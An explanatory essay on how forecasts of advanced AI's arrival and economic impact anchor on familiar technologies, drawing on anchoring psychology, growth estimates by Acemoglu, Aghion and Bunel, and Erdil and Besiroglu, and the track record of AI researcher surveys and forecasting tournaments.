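# Forecasting advanced AI: anchoring on familiar technology and allowing for novelty

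## What does it mean to anchor an AI forecast on familiar technology?

Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters predict when such systems will exist, what they will be able to do, and how much they will change the economy. No machine of that kind has existed before, so forecasters start from something they already know, such as office software, electricity, the AI systems on sale today, or a human worker. This starting point often affects the forecast more than the reasoning that follows. Relying on it this heavily can be a sound use of evidence or the mistake that psychologists call anchoring.

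In *AI and Growth*, the economists Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated how much AI will raise output over ten years by comparing it with two earlier technologies. The first was digital technology in the United States, where labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, as firms adopted it. If AI has the same effect, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year, making the economy about 8% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The second was electricity in Europe, where annual productivity growth rose from 1.8% before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932. If AI matches that increase, it will add 1.3 points a year, or about 14% after a decade.

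A forecast that starts from the human worker comes out very differently. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) supposed that computers could broadly replace employees. The supply of human workers grows slowly, whatever employers spend, but the supply of digital workers would grow as fast as companies could buy hardware. From estimates of the human brain's computing power and the price of chips, they put the cost of one digital worker at roughly $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests about a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, and ten years of 30% growth would make it almost fourteen times as large. They don't predict this for the coming decade, but they put the odds of widespread automation and growth on this scale by 2100 at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models outside the conditions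 in which economists have tested them.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The highest estimate comes from a model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect growth like that in the United States within ten years.

### Anchoring on a number

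In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described how people estimate an unknown quantity by adjusting from a starting value. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for groups that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 for groups that saw it stop at 65. The wheel's number influenced the estimates even though it was irrelevant to the question, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people adjust too little, and they called the resulting pull towards the starting value anchoring.

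People also make their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and guessed the rest from there, which left both groups far too low. AI forecasting is closer to this than to the wheel experiment, because many people work out the first steps from present figures and extend them by feel.

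The same habit makes ranges too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but it fell outside them about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman partly attributed this to anchoring, because people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 points a year and adds a margin on either side can make the margin too small for the same reason.

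### Anchoring on a category

A forecaster can also anchor on a kind of thing, such as software. Classing AI as software leads the forecaster to expect a tool that waits for a user, that firms buy to do existing work more cheaply, that takes years to install properly, and whose effect on growth fades once everyone has it. Each of these expectations may be true of AI, but the forecaster adopts them together and seldom checks them one at a time. The wheel-of-fortune experiment is only indirect evidence for this kind of anchoring, because Tversky and Kahneman treated judgments about what class a thing belongs to separately, as judgments people make by resemblance.

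A well-known low estimate shows the difference between the two sorts of anchor. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each, and concluded that AI would add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Acemoglu's more recent figure is about 0.55%. Aghion and Bunel kept his formula but disputed his inputs. In their baseline, AI can help with 60% of tasks, using it is profitable in 50% of those, it saves 40% of the labour cost, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of such work. The product is 6.8% over the decade, or 0.68 points a year. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

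Arguing about the inputs can therefore change this forecast almost eighteenfold, but it cannot raise it to 30% a year. Even with the first three inputs set to 100%, the formula yields only 57% over the decade, less than 6% a year, because it counts savings on work that people already do. That choice of what to count limits the forecast whatever numbers are used. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) makes this complaint about Acemoglu's estimate. It calls the estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots), but argues that in ten years AI should be doing many tasks that current systems cannot do at all. This is a fair description of Acemoglu's assumption. Whether the assumption is wrong depends on how soon such abilities appear and how quickly firms adopt them, and the formula does not estimate either.

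The category a forecaster puts AI in also determines the shape of the forecast over time. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. An invention like the light bulb speeds up productivity growth while people are adopting it, after which output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. Technologies like the dynamo and the microscope affect growth for longer. Forecasters who choose different comparisons could therefore expect similar growth for the first ten years but very different growth over the next thirty.

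### Reference classes and base rates

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* tells a story about his own misjudgment that illustrates most of the vocabulary for reasoning from past cases. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared at the same stage. Fox's own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but he recalled that about 40% of those teams never finished and that the rest took between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished after eight years, but nobody ever used the textbook.

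The other teams are a **reference class**, the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns a new case in order to predict it. The 40% is a **base rate**, meaning how often an outcome occurred within the reference class. A forecast made from that record is an **outside view**. The team's own estimate was an **inside view**, a forecast based on the particulars of the case itself, such as how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke. He claims only that an outside view based on a well-chosen reference class will be roughly right.

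People who argue about AI have come to use "outside view" for much more than reference-class forecasting. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the uses he had heard, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts, and finding an idea too weird to believe. Some readers replied that the broad sense still captures a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Perhaps it does, but the good reputation of reference classes should not lead us to trust a feeling that something sounds like science fiction.

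Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which draws on fewer and less similar cases. By that standard, the 0.8 and 1.3 point figures are analogies, because each is based on a single wave of technology in a single region, whereas Fox could think of quite a few curriculum teams. There is a separate dispute about which past cases belong with advanced AI.

### Two possible errors

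Kahneman recommends starting from a base rate, and writes that the baseline prediction should be "the anchor for further adjustments". If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should guess higher. Anchoring on the average is a bias only when you adjust too little for new information like this.

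A forecast can stay close to its starting point without being anchored, because the starting point may be informative. The record of electricity carries some information and should influence a forecast, whereas the wheel of fortune carried none, so any influence it had was a mistake. Relying on a familiar technology becomes an error when the new case differs in a way that matters to the outcome and the forecaster does not adjust enough. For example, Aghion and Bunel say their estimates leave out AI that helps to produce new ideas. A reader who expects AI to do little research in the next ten years can reasonably stay near 0.8 points, but one who expects it to do most of the research and still answers 0.8 has anchored.

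The opposite mistake, ignoring the past, is at least as easy to make. Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers have a strong tendency "to consider problems as unique" and to neglect the statistics of the past. Textbook projects, for example, are delayed by different events, such as illnesses, divorces and trouble with officials, but most of them finish late. Kahneman and Lovallo add that the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case at hand, is also anchored, on plans and scenarios. A forecaster who ignores the history of electricity and reasons from a company's roadmap is therefore still using an anchor.

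| Error | What the forecaster does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a new kind of thing for an ordinary one | Stays near the precedent although the new case differs in ways that change the outcome | Large changes arrive before governments, firms and workers have prepared for them |
| Taking an ordinary thing for a new kind | Drops the precedent although the differences barely affect the outcome | Money and political effort go into an upheaval that never comes, and later warnings lose credibility |

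The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect that if AI progress is rapid, the share of American adults who work or look for work will fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing around 10 million of the lost jobs. A government that had planned for better office software would have only retraining courses to offer. But the economists also expect a universal basic income to lower the same share by two percentage points, which would be a real loss if the disruption never happened.

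### Capability forecasts and impact forecasts

A **capability forecast** predicts what AI systems will be able to do, while an **impact forecast** predicts what AI will change in the economy or society. Karger and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI's economic effects unavoidably combine the two, and they designed their survey to separate them. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030, told respondents that the levels referred to ability, not adoption, and asked what the economy would look like under each. An ability counted only if AI could supply it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

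The economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. Even moderate progress would include AI that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Yet they expected the American economy to grow at about 2.5% a year, against a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Even for rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30% growth is plausible with roughly comparable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, grouped the economists' written reasons, which included the decades that passed before electrification and personal computers raised productivity, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. These arguments from past cases bear on AI's economic impact, not on the forecast of its capabilities.

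Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and a smaller part from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. The economists were also quite uncertain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid case.

A forecast can therefore be right about one and wrong about the other. An engineer around 1890 who foresaw electric motors in every factory and expected productivity to jump within a few years would have been right about the motors but decades early about productivity. Mistakes can also cancel out. Acemoglu's 0.55% forecast could prove correct even if AI became far more capable over the decade than his inputs imply, as long as firms were slow enough to adopt it. Its accuracy would then be little evidence that he had judged AI's capabilities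 correctly.

The thresholds also differ, so a number given for one definition does not apply to another. The rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues includes robots that can help in any home or factory. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on AI that can replace human labour across most or all of the economy's tasks. Advanced AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work, is a lower threshold, since a system could meet it without being able to fix a pipe. If plumbing and building work still need people, those jobs may hold back everything that depends on them, so the arrival of advanced AI alone does not imply growth of 30% a year.

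## Why do people picture new technology as a version of the old?

An economist who compares AI with electricity has usually thought about the comparison and can defend it, but many comparisons begin with a familiar example that people reason from before asking whether it fits. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, mostly by testing students on questions unrelated to AI. Their experiments help explain why forecasts stay close to their starting points, though they can't show whether a particular forecast is wrong.

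### Stopping at the first plausible answer

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the experimenters supplied the starting number. Forecasters usually supply their own, which may work differently. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) had people describe how they reached their estimates. Participants described adjusting from a starting value only when they had come up with it themselves.

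In one question, Epley and Gilovich ask what year Americans elected George Washington president. Someone who doesn't know may still remember that the colonies declared independence in 1776 and that the election came later. This person starts at 1776 and moves forward to the first year that sounds right, which will probably be earlier than the correct answer, 1789.

*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) reports two sets of experiments on why such adjustments fall short. According to Simmons and colleagues (2010), a person moves away from the starting value, checks whether the new value is good enough, and moves again if it isn't. Most people have little reason to keep revising and find a wide range of values plausible, so they tend to settle on a plausible value near where they started.

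If that is right, anchoring should be worst where the plausible range is widest, and few ranges are wider than the range of published estimates of AI's effect on growth. A forecaster who starts from electricity, at 1.3 points a year, can stop adjusting at 2 because it is plausible, while one who starts from the digital worker, at 30, can stop at 20 and consider that cautious.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers a different explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too large. In one experiment, participants first considered whether an outcome would fall within a certain distance of the anchor. They adjusted less when that distance was small, presumably because any given adjustment then felt more extreme. Someone who has spent an hour debating whether AI will add 0.5 or 1 point a year may find 5 points outlandish partly for this reason.

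It also matters whether people know which way to adjust. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons and colleagues argue that people adjust from other people's numbers too, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when they are unsure of the direction. They therefore doubt that self-made and supplied anchors differ fundamentally. AI forecasters often face this uncertainty. People who estimate the date of Washington's election from 1776 know to adjust later, but nobody can be sure whether AI will do more or less for growth than electricity did, so extra effort may not help forecasters who start from electricity, because they might adjust the wrong way.

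Attempts to repeat the 2006 experiments have supported the effect better than the explanation. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence that a warning does not change how far people adjust from their own starting values. Röseler and colleagues (2024) found robust anchoring, but its size did not change with a warning, mental load or a liking for hard thinking. If people stopped adjusting early because they couldn't be bothered to continue, those who like hard thinking should have shown less anchoring. The result also suggests that warning a panel of forecasters about anchoring before they start won't help much.

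### Building the new out of the known

A familiar example can anchor people's ideas, just as a number can anchor their estimates. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent animals for a distant planet. Most of the creatures had features typical of animals on Earth, such as eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. People who design imaginary coins also stay close to the coins they know.

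In a later experiment, 140 children and 60 adults looked at varying numbers of invented animals and then drew their own. Every example had antennae, four legs and a tail. Children who saw more examples were more likely to draw antennae, and the older children's and adults' drawings were more original when they had seen fewer examples. Seeing more examples therefore didn't help people depart from the pattern, because every example followed it.

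Something similar may happen when people imagine AI in ten years' time. They have seen many chatbots, which answer in text and wait for the next question. If they base their picture of the future on these examples, we would expect them to imagine "LLMs, but better", the assumption that Erdil objected to in Acemoglu's estimate.

Ward's participants were inventing animals rather than predicting them, so the experiment shows where imagined features come from but not how often they are right. We can't check the drawings because nobody knows what lives on other planets. Eyes and legs may be common there for the same reasons as here, so a person trying to guess correctly might sensibly include them.

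### The first label

When a product fits no existing category, people have to understand it through one they already know. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, studied this with the digital camera, when it was so new that none of the 40 people in a preliminary test had ever seen or used one. The device had features in common with both a film camera and a computer scanner. The researchers made two advertisements with the same photograph and description, but one headline compared the device to a camera and the other to a scanner.

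The researchers showed both advertisements to 128 students, varying which came first. They also gave the students a plan of an electronics shop and asked where they would look for the device. Some students answered after the first advertisement and some after the second. Among those who had seen only one when asked, 74% chose the camera department if it was the camera advertisement, against 32% if it was the scanner advertisement. Among those who had seen both, 59% chose the camera department if the camera advertisement came first, against 35% if it came second. The students who had seen both had the same information, so only the order can explain the difference between 59% and 35%.

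The category also affected what students expected of the device. Moreau and colleagues showed them three pictures of a flowering tree, identical except in sharpness, and asked which one the device would produce. On a scale from 1 to 3, students who had classed it as a camera after seeing both advertisements chose an average sharpness of 1.79, compared with 1.41 for those who had classed it as a computer accessory. Students who expected sharper pictures also liked the device more. However, the correlation between category and expected sharpness was only 0.24, which means that category accounted for about 6% of the variation.

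Moreau and colleagues suggest that when people hear a new product described in terms of two familiar categories, they fill the gaps in their knowledge from the first one they hear. Their picture of the product then has so little in common with the second category that they can't easily draw on it too. Many people first met AI as a chat window, and they may likewise have filled in the rest from what they knew of chat windows.

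A second experiment, with 83 students, tested a remedy. This time the advertisements explained that the device took pictures as a camera does and processed them as a scanner does. Among students who saw both advertisements before choosing a department, the order no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the gap between the two orders, 57% against 31%, was slightly wider than in the first experiment. The difference probably missed significance because fewer students took part, and Moreau and colleagues say it is hard to conclude from this result that the remedy worked.

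The better evidence comes from the students who chose a department after one advertisement and then saw the other. In the first experiment, these students' choice of department still predicted the sharpness they expected (a correlation of 0.34), but in the second it did not (−0.04). Saying exactly how two things are alike may therefore stop people from assuming they are alike in other ways. For AI, that would mean saying that it resembles software in that copies cost little, and resembles an employee in that a manager can hand it a whole task, instead of calling it either one. This advice is based on only one small experiment on advertisements.

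The first label did not necessarily mislead anyone. "Camera" was a good category for the digital camera, and some students happened to see it first.

### Growth that intuition can't follow

A forecaster who puts a new technology in the right category can still misjudge how fast it will change. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue, by intuition, a series that grew exponentially, multiplying by the same factor at each step. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

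Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that grows exponentially, from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. They also summarise the formula that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to people's answers. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b sets the speed of growth, people answer as if each step multiplied the series by αe^(βb). Here α is usually 1 or a little more, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

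A person with α at 1 and β at 0.2 would predict about 400 for 1980. A person working from a graph would predict about 180, barely above the last value shown. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times as large after five years, but a person with α at 1 and β at 0.2 would expect it only to double in that time.

People don't have this difficulty with every kind of trend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* suggests that a shortage of data is not the cause either. In this account, people continue the series steadily enough but misperceive how fast it is growing.

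People predict exponential growth much better when the series is inverted so that the numbers shrink. Timmers and Wagenaar took this idea from Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication problem, where descending order produced better estimates. They gave 35 students shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. Among those asked to predict the later value, the best quarter answered correctly, and the middle student took more than half of the growth rate into account instead of a fifth. In a shrinking series, the numbers shown cover most of the distance to the answer, and the values cannot fall below zero. Forecasters can do the same with AI trends by tracking the falling price of a fixed piece of work instead of the rising amount of work that a dollar buys.

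Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to use formal mathematics, which limits how far their experiments apply to forecasting. Anyone who fits a curve with a computer will get 22,026. But that person, or a minister reading the forecast, still uses intuition to decide whether to believe the result. Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers will find 22,026 harder to believe than 3, although both follow from the same rate of change.

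The disbelief is sometimes justified. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential eventually reach some limit, so a curve that flattens may describe the long run better. Outside the laboratory, then, a person who has watched many trends level off has a good reason to guess low. That reason doesn't justify the low answers in these experiments, at least where the question says that nothing will stop the trend. A forecaster who relies on it has to say what the limit is and when the trend will reach it.

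### One question with two answers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two ways she asked about human-level AI. She asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. She also asked, at the end of a list of questions about particular occupations, when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 to the first question and 2138 to the second.

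Grace described these as two ways of asking the same thing. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because a machine that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Both definitions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain why the date for occupations is 77 years later.

The list of occupations may explain the difference between the two dates. A respondent who has just thought about particular jobs may go on to picture the job that would take longest to automate, while "every task" brings nothing particular to mind. That would be Ward's mechanism, in which examples shape what people imagine. Alexander's explanation is simpler. Many of these researchers built vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in such terms, so they formed an opinion on the spot, and small changes of wording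 can sway such an opinion. We can't tell from the two dates which explanation is right, and both may be.

The survey's respondents also gave inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they had to supply a year or a probability. When Grace asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of managing a certain image-classification task, the answer was 2020, but when she asked for the chance that AI would manage it by 2026, the answer was still 50%.

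Alexander suspects that forecasters also anchor on a length of time. He cites Platt's Law, a half-serious observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If people choose a number of years that feels right for something "hard but not impossible", their predicted date should get one year later every year. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, six years after the first, the median milestone was predicted three years later than before, half the shift expected if forecasters always gave the same number of years. The comparison is rough because only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before, and some of the shift may reflect sincere changes of mind. Predictions for three milestones also became much earlier, including proving publishable mathematical theorems, which moved 29 years earlier.

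### When the familiar thing is a person

People stay near whatever they start from, so none of these mechanisms favours caution in itself. Some familiar things are much grander than office software, including the human mind and the thinking machine of novels and films, which has a will of its own and usually turns on its makers.

People imagine extraterrestrials with more human bodies when the creatures are supposed to be intelligent, be emotionally complex or have opposable thumbs. They could easily infer other human traits in the same way when a machine writes fluent prose. In people, fluency goes with common sense, steady aims and the ability to learn a new job, so an observer who has seen only the prose may credit the machine with all of these.

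How hard a task is for people is a poor, though tempting, guide to how hard it is for machines. In both of Grace's surveys, the researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within about four years. When Alexander wrote, AI could write a school history essay but had still not beaten those players, whereas a teenager who can write the essay can also pick up the game.

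People may first class AI as an "employee", just as they may class it as "software". They then expect it to notice what needs doing and take over a whole role, so they may predict mass replacement when AI only does a list of separate tasks well. Learning that intuition underestimates exponential growth can also lead people to expect too much. They may distrust every doubt about a rising curve, including the sound doubt that something the growth depends on will run out, and they can attribute other people's lower forecasts to faulty intuition.

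### Do experts anchor too?

Laboratory anchoring may have little to do with expert forecasting. An economist who starts from electricity has chosen it for a reason, unlike the people in the experiment, who got their starting number from a wheel of fortune. Experts also write down their formulas, so critics can check each input and would probably notice an irrelevant number in Aghion and Bunel's multiplication.

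Expertise is only a partial defence, though. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that even people with an advanced education in mathematics misjudge exponential growth. Schonger and Sele asked highly educated people who knew about the bias how much difference it would make to cut growth from a high rate to a low one. The participants vastly underestimated the difference, though less so when they saw the growth as doubling times instead of percentages. The 352 researchers in Grace's survey knew about machine learning, but the question's wording still moved their median forecast by 77 years.

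These findings apply most strongly to experts who answer quickly about a subject close to their own. Grace's respondents knew how to build AI systems but not necessarily how to predict when they would arrive, and they had dozens of questions to answer. A forecaster who spends months on a model has time to notice an inconsistency between two dates, but may never change the comparison the model started from. The forecaster may have good reasons for that comparison, but people can find good reasons for a choice after making it.

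An experiment like the one on digital cameras could separate the two. Researchers would give professional forecasters the case for comparing AI with electricity and the case for comparing it with a human worker, reversing the order for half of them, and then ask everyone for a growth forecast. If both halves gave similar forecasts, the starting point would not have biased them. If the forecasts were far apart, at least one half would have anchored on the case it read first.

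## How have forecasts built on existing systems fared?

Experiments on students show that people's estimates shift toward a starting point, but they don't show whether this has made real AI forecasts too low or too high. We can now compare some of those forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasters started from the AI systems of their day. This has made some forecasts too low and others too high, even though it sounds like a careful approach.

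### Today's AI as the template

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how far computers could take over people's jobs. In a passage that Erdil quotes, they wrote that a computer's abilities ultimately depend on a programmer who can write rules for every contingency, and that computers would therefore do best on problems that people could specify and where success could be measured. This was true of ordinary programs. Over the next decade, however, developers trained neural networks on huge numbers of examples instead of writing rules. The resulting language models can do many tasks even though nobody understands the computations inside them.

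Frey and Osborne were right to expect computers to do well on tasks with a measurable standard of success, but their reason no longer holds. Such a standard still helps because developers can use it to reward a model for right answers during training.

Frey and Osborne started from a modest idea of a computer but still put 47% of American jobs at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, far fewer than half of those jobs have gone, although they were estimating which jobs computers could do, not which ones employers would automate.

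By the mid-2010s, the most successful AI systems were supervised learners, which use labelled examples to predict the label of a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb called them "prediction machines". They reasoned that AI would make prediction cheap, so firms would use far more of it and in surprising places. Erdil objects that they assumed future AI would be a more accurate version of these supervised learners, and that generative AI, which writes text and draws pictures, proved this assumption wrong.

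The label "prediction machine" is literally accurate for a chatbot, which developers first train to predict the next word of a text. But the expectations that came with the label were wrong. Someone who pictured cheaper credit scoring would probably not have guessed that a good enough predictor of text could also write a working computer program.

In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil points out that it doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Ng was describing the AI of 2016, so the table is misleading only as a guide to 2025.

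The economist Robin Hanson based his forecast on experts' sense of progress instead of a list of abilities. In 2012 he asked AI researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their field had come in the previous twenty years, then extended their answers at the same rate. This put human-level AI a century or more away. If an expert said a tenth, for example, the remaining nine tenths would take another 180 years. It is too early to tell whether the forecast is wrong. It assumes that progress is steady and that researchers can judge the total distance to human-level AI before anyone has reached it.

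Erdil picked these four cases to make an argument, so they are not a fair sample of past forecasts. His claim is also narrower than the cases suggest. He thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does passably, but a bad one for tasks it can't yet do at all. For those, he prefers to reason from the resources the human brain needs.

### The arithmetic behind a small number

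Erdil accuses Acemoglu's forecast of the same mistake, and his reconstruction of the sum makes it possible to see where today's AI enters.

The first input is the share of US tasks that language models could affect, about 20% when weighted by wages. The second is the share of those tasks that firms would find worth automating, 23%. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. AI saves about 30% of the labour cost on each of these, and labour makes up about half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%. The same money then buys 1/0.85, or about 1.176, times as much work, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying that gain by the 4.6% of tasks gives an overall gain of about 0.8% over ten years.

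Acemoglu's own estimate is 0.66%. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of tasks directly by the average cost saving, without converting 15% to 17.6%. Without that conversion, Erdil's inputs give 0.69%. The remaining difference is due to rounding, since 0.66% implies a saving of about 14.3% rather than 15%. The reconstruction is therefore close enough to show how the result changes with different inputs.

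| Tasks AI could affect | Share of those worth automating | Tasks that become cheaper | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 23% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 5.3% |

If AI becomes more capable but firms still automate fewer than a quarter of the tasks it could do, the forecast gain rises only a little (second row). It rises much more if AI also becomes cheap enough to use wherever it works. If 30% of all tasks become cheaper, the gain is more than six times the original estimate.

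The 23% figure is especially questionable because it comes from a study of computer vision (systems that interpret images), and Acemoglu applied it to language models. It also reflects what was worth automating when the study appeared, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that cheaper AI won't change the figure much.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early measurements of AI's benefits come from what he calls easy-to-learn tasks. MIT Sloan describes these as tasks in which an action leads directly to an outcome and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is a hard task, because the right answer depends on many details about the patient and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct. Acemoglu expects smaller savings, at least at first, as AI spreads to more work of this kind.

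Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than the older templates did. AI has improved greatly at mathematics and programming, which are difficult for people but easy in his sense because a computer can check the answers. The progress of the last few years is therefore consistent with his argument, and it doesn't show that AI will soon learn to handle hard tasks such as diagnosing a persistent cough.

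Programmers should be among the first workers to save a lot of time, so later evidence about them is a useful check on the 30% saving. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a newer METR study that found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, a time saving of 4% to 17%. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, employees reported an average speed-up of four times, which would save 75% of the time.

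Acemoglu's input is higher than the measured savings and far lower than the reported ones. Anthropic's employees build the product they were rating, and the update says they probably overestimate its benefits. But the company's engineers may also have better tools, and more practice with them, than the developers in METR's studies. This evidence doesn't establish whether 30% is a fair average across the economy.

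### Surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 about when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and Alexander compared their answers with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 group did very well. They put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had even predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

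The 2022 group forecast badly. Nine milestones had arrived by the time Alexander checked, all sooner than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away. AI had already reached some of the others when Grace asked. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to do this in 2027.

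The forecasters who made this last mistake started from AI that was already out of date, which doesn't fit the idea that forecasters stay too close to current systems. If this was common, an accurate account of what systems could already do would have improved the forecasts more than imagining future ones.

The researchers also got the order wrong. The correlation between how soon they expected each milestone and how soon it came was only 0.1 to 0.2, so moving all their dates earlier wouldn't have improved the forecasts much.

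Professional forecasters have made similar errors. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for four AI benchmarks, or standard test sets, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each. The best system at the time solved 7% of the competition mathematics problems in one benchmark, MATH, and the forecasters predicted 52% by the middle of 2025. Steinhardt found this startling and said that his own range might not have reached 50%. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022, so even a forecast that had seemed startlingly high was far too cautious. Progress was slow, however, on another of the four benchmarks, which tested whether vision systems could handle images altered to fool them.

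In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 subject experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier contests, answered the same questions and spent four months exchanging arguments in teams (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*). They stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

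| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% isn't wrong just because the event happened, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 cases. Four such surprises are stronger evidence of bad forecasting, but they count for less than four independent failures because they all came from improvements in the same language models. It is fair to conclude that both groups underestimated how fast these models would improve, the superforecasters by more.

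The teams' written reasons for expecting advanced AI sooner or later, which Hadshar lists, help explain why. Some teams pointed to impressive recent progress, and others replied that this anchored too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. For these four questions, the recent past would have been a better guide than the longer view.

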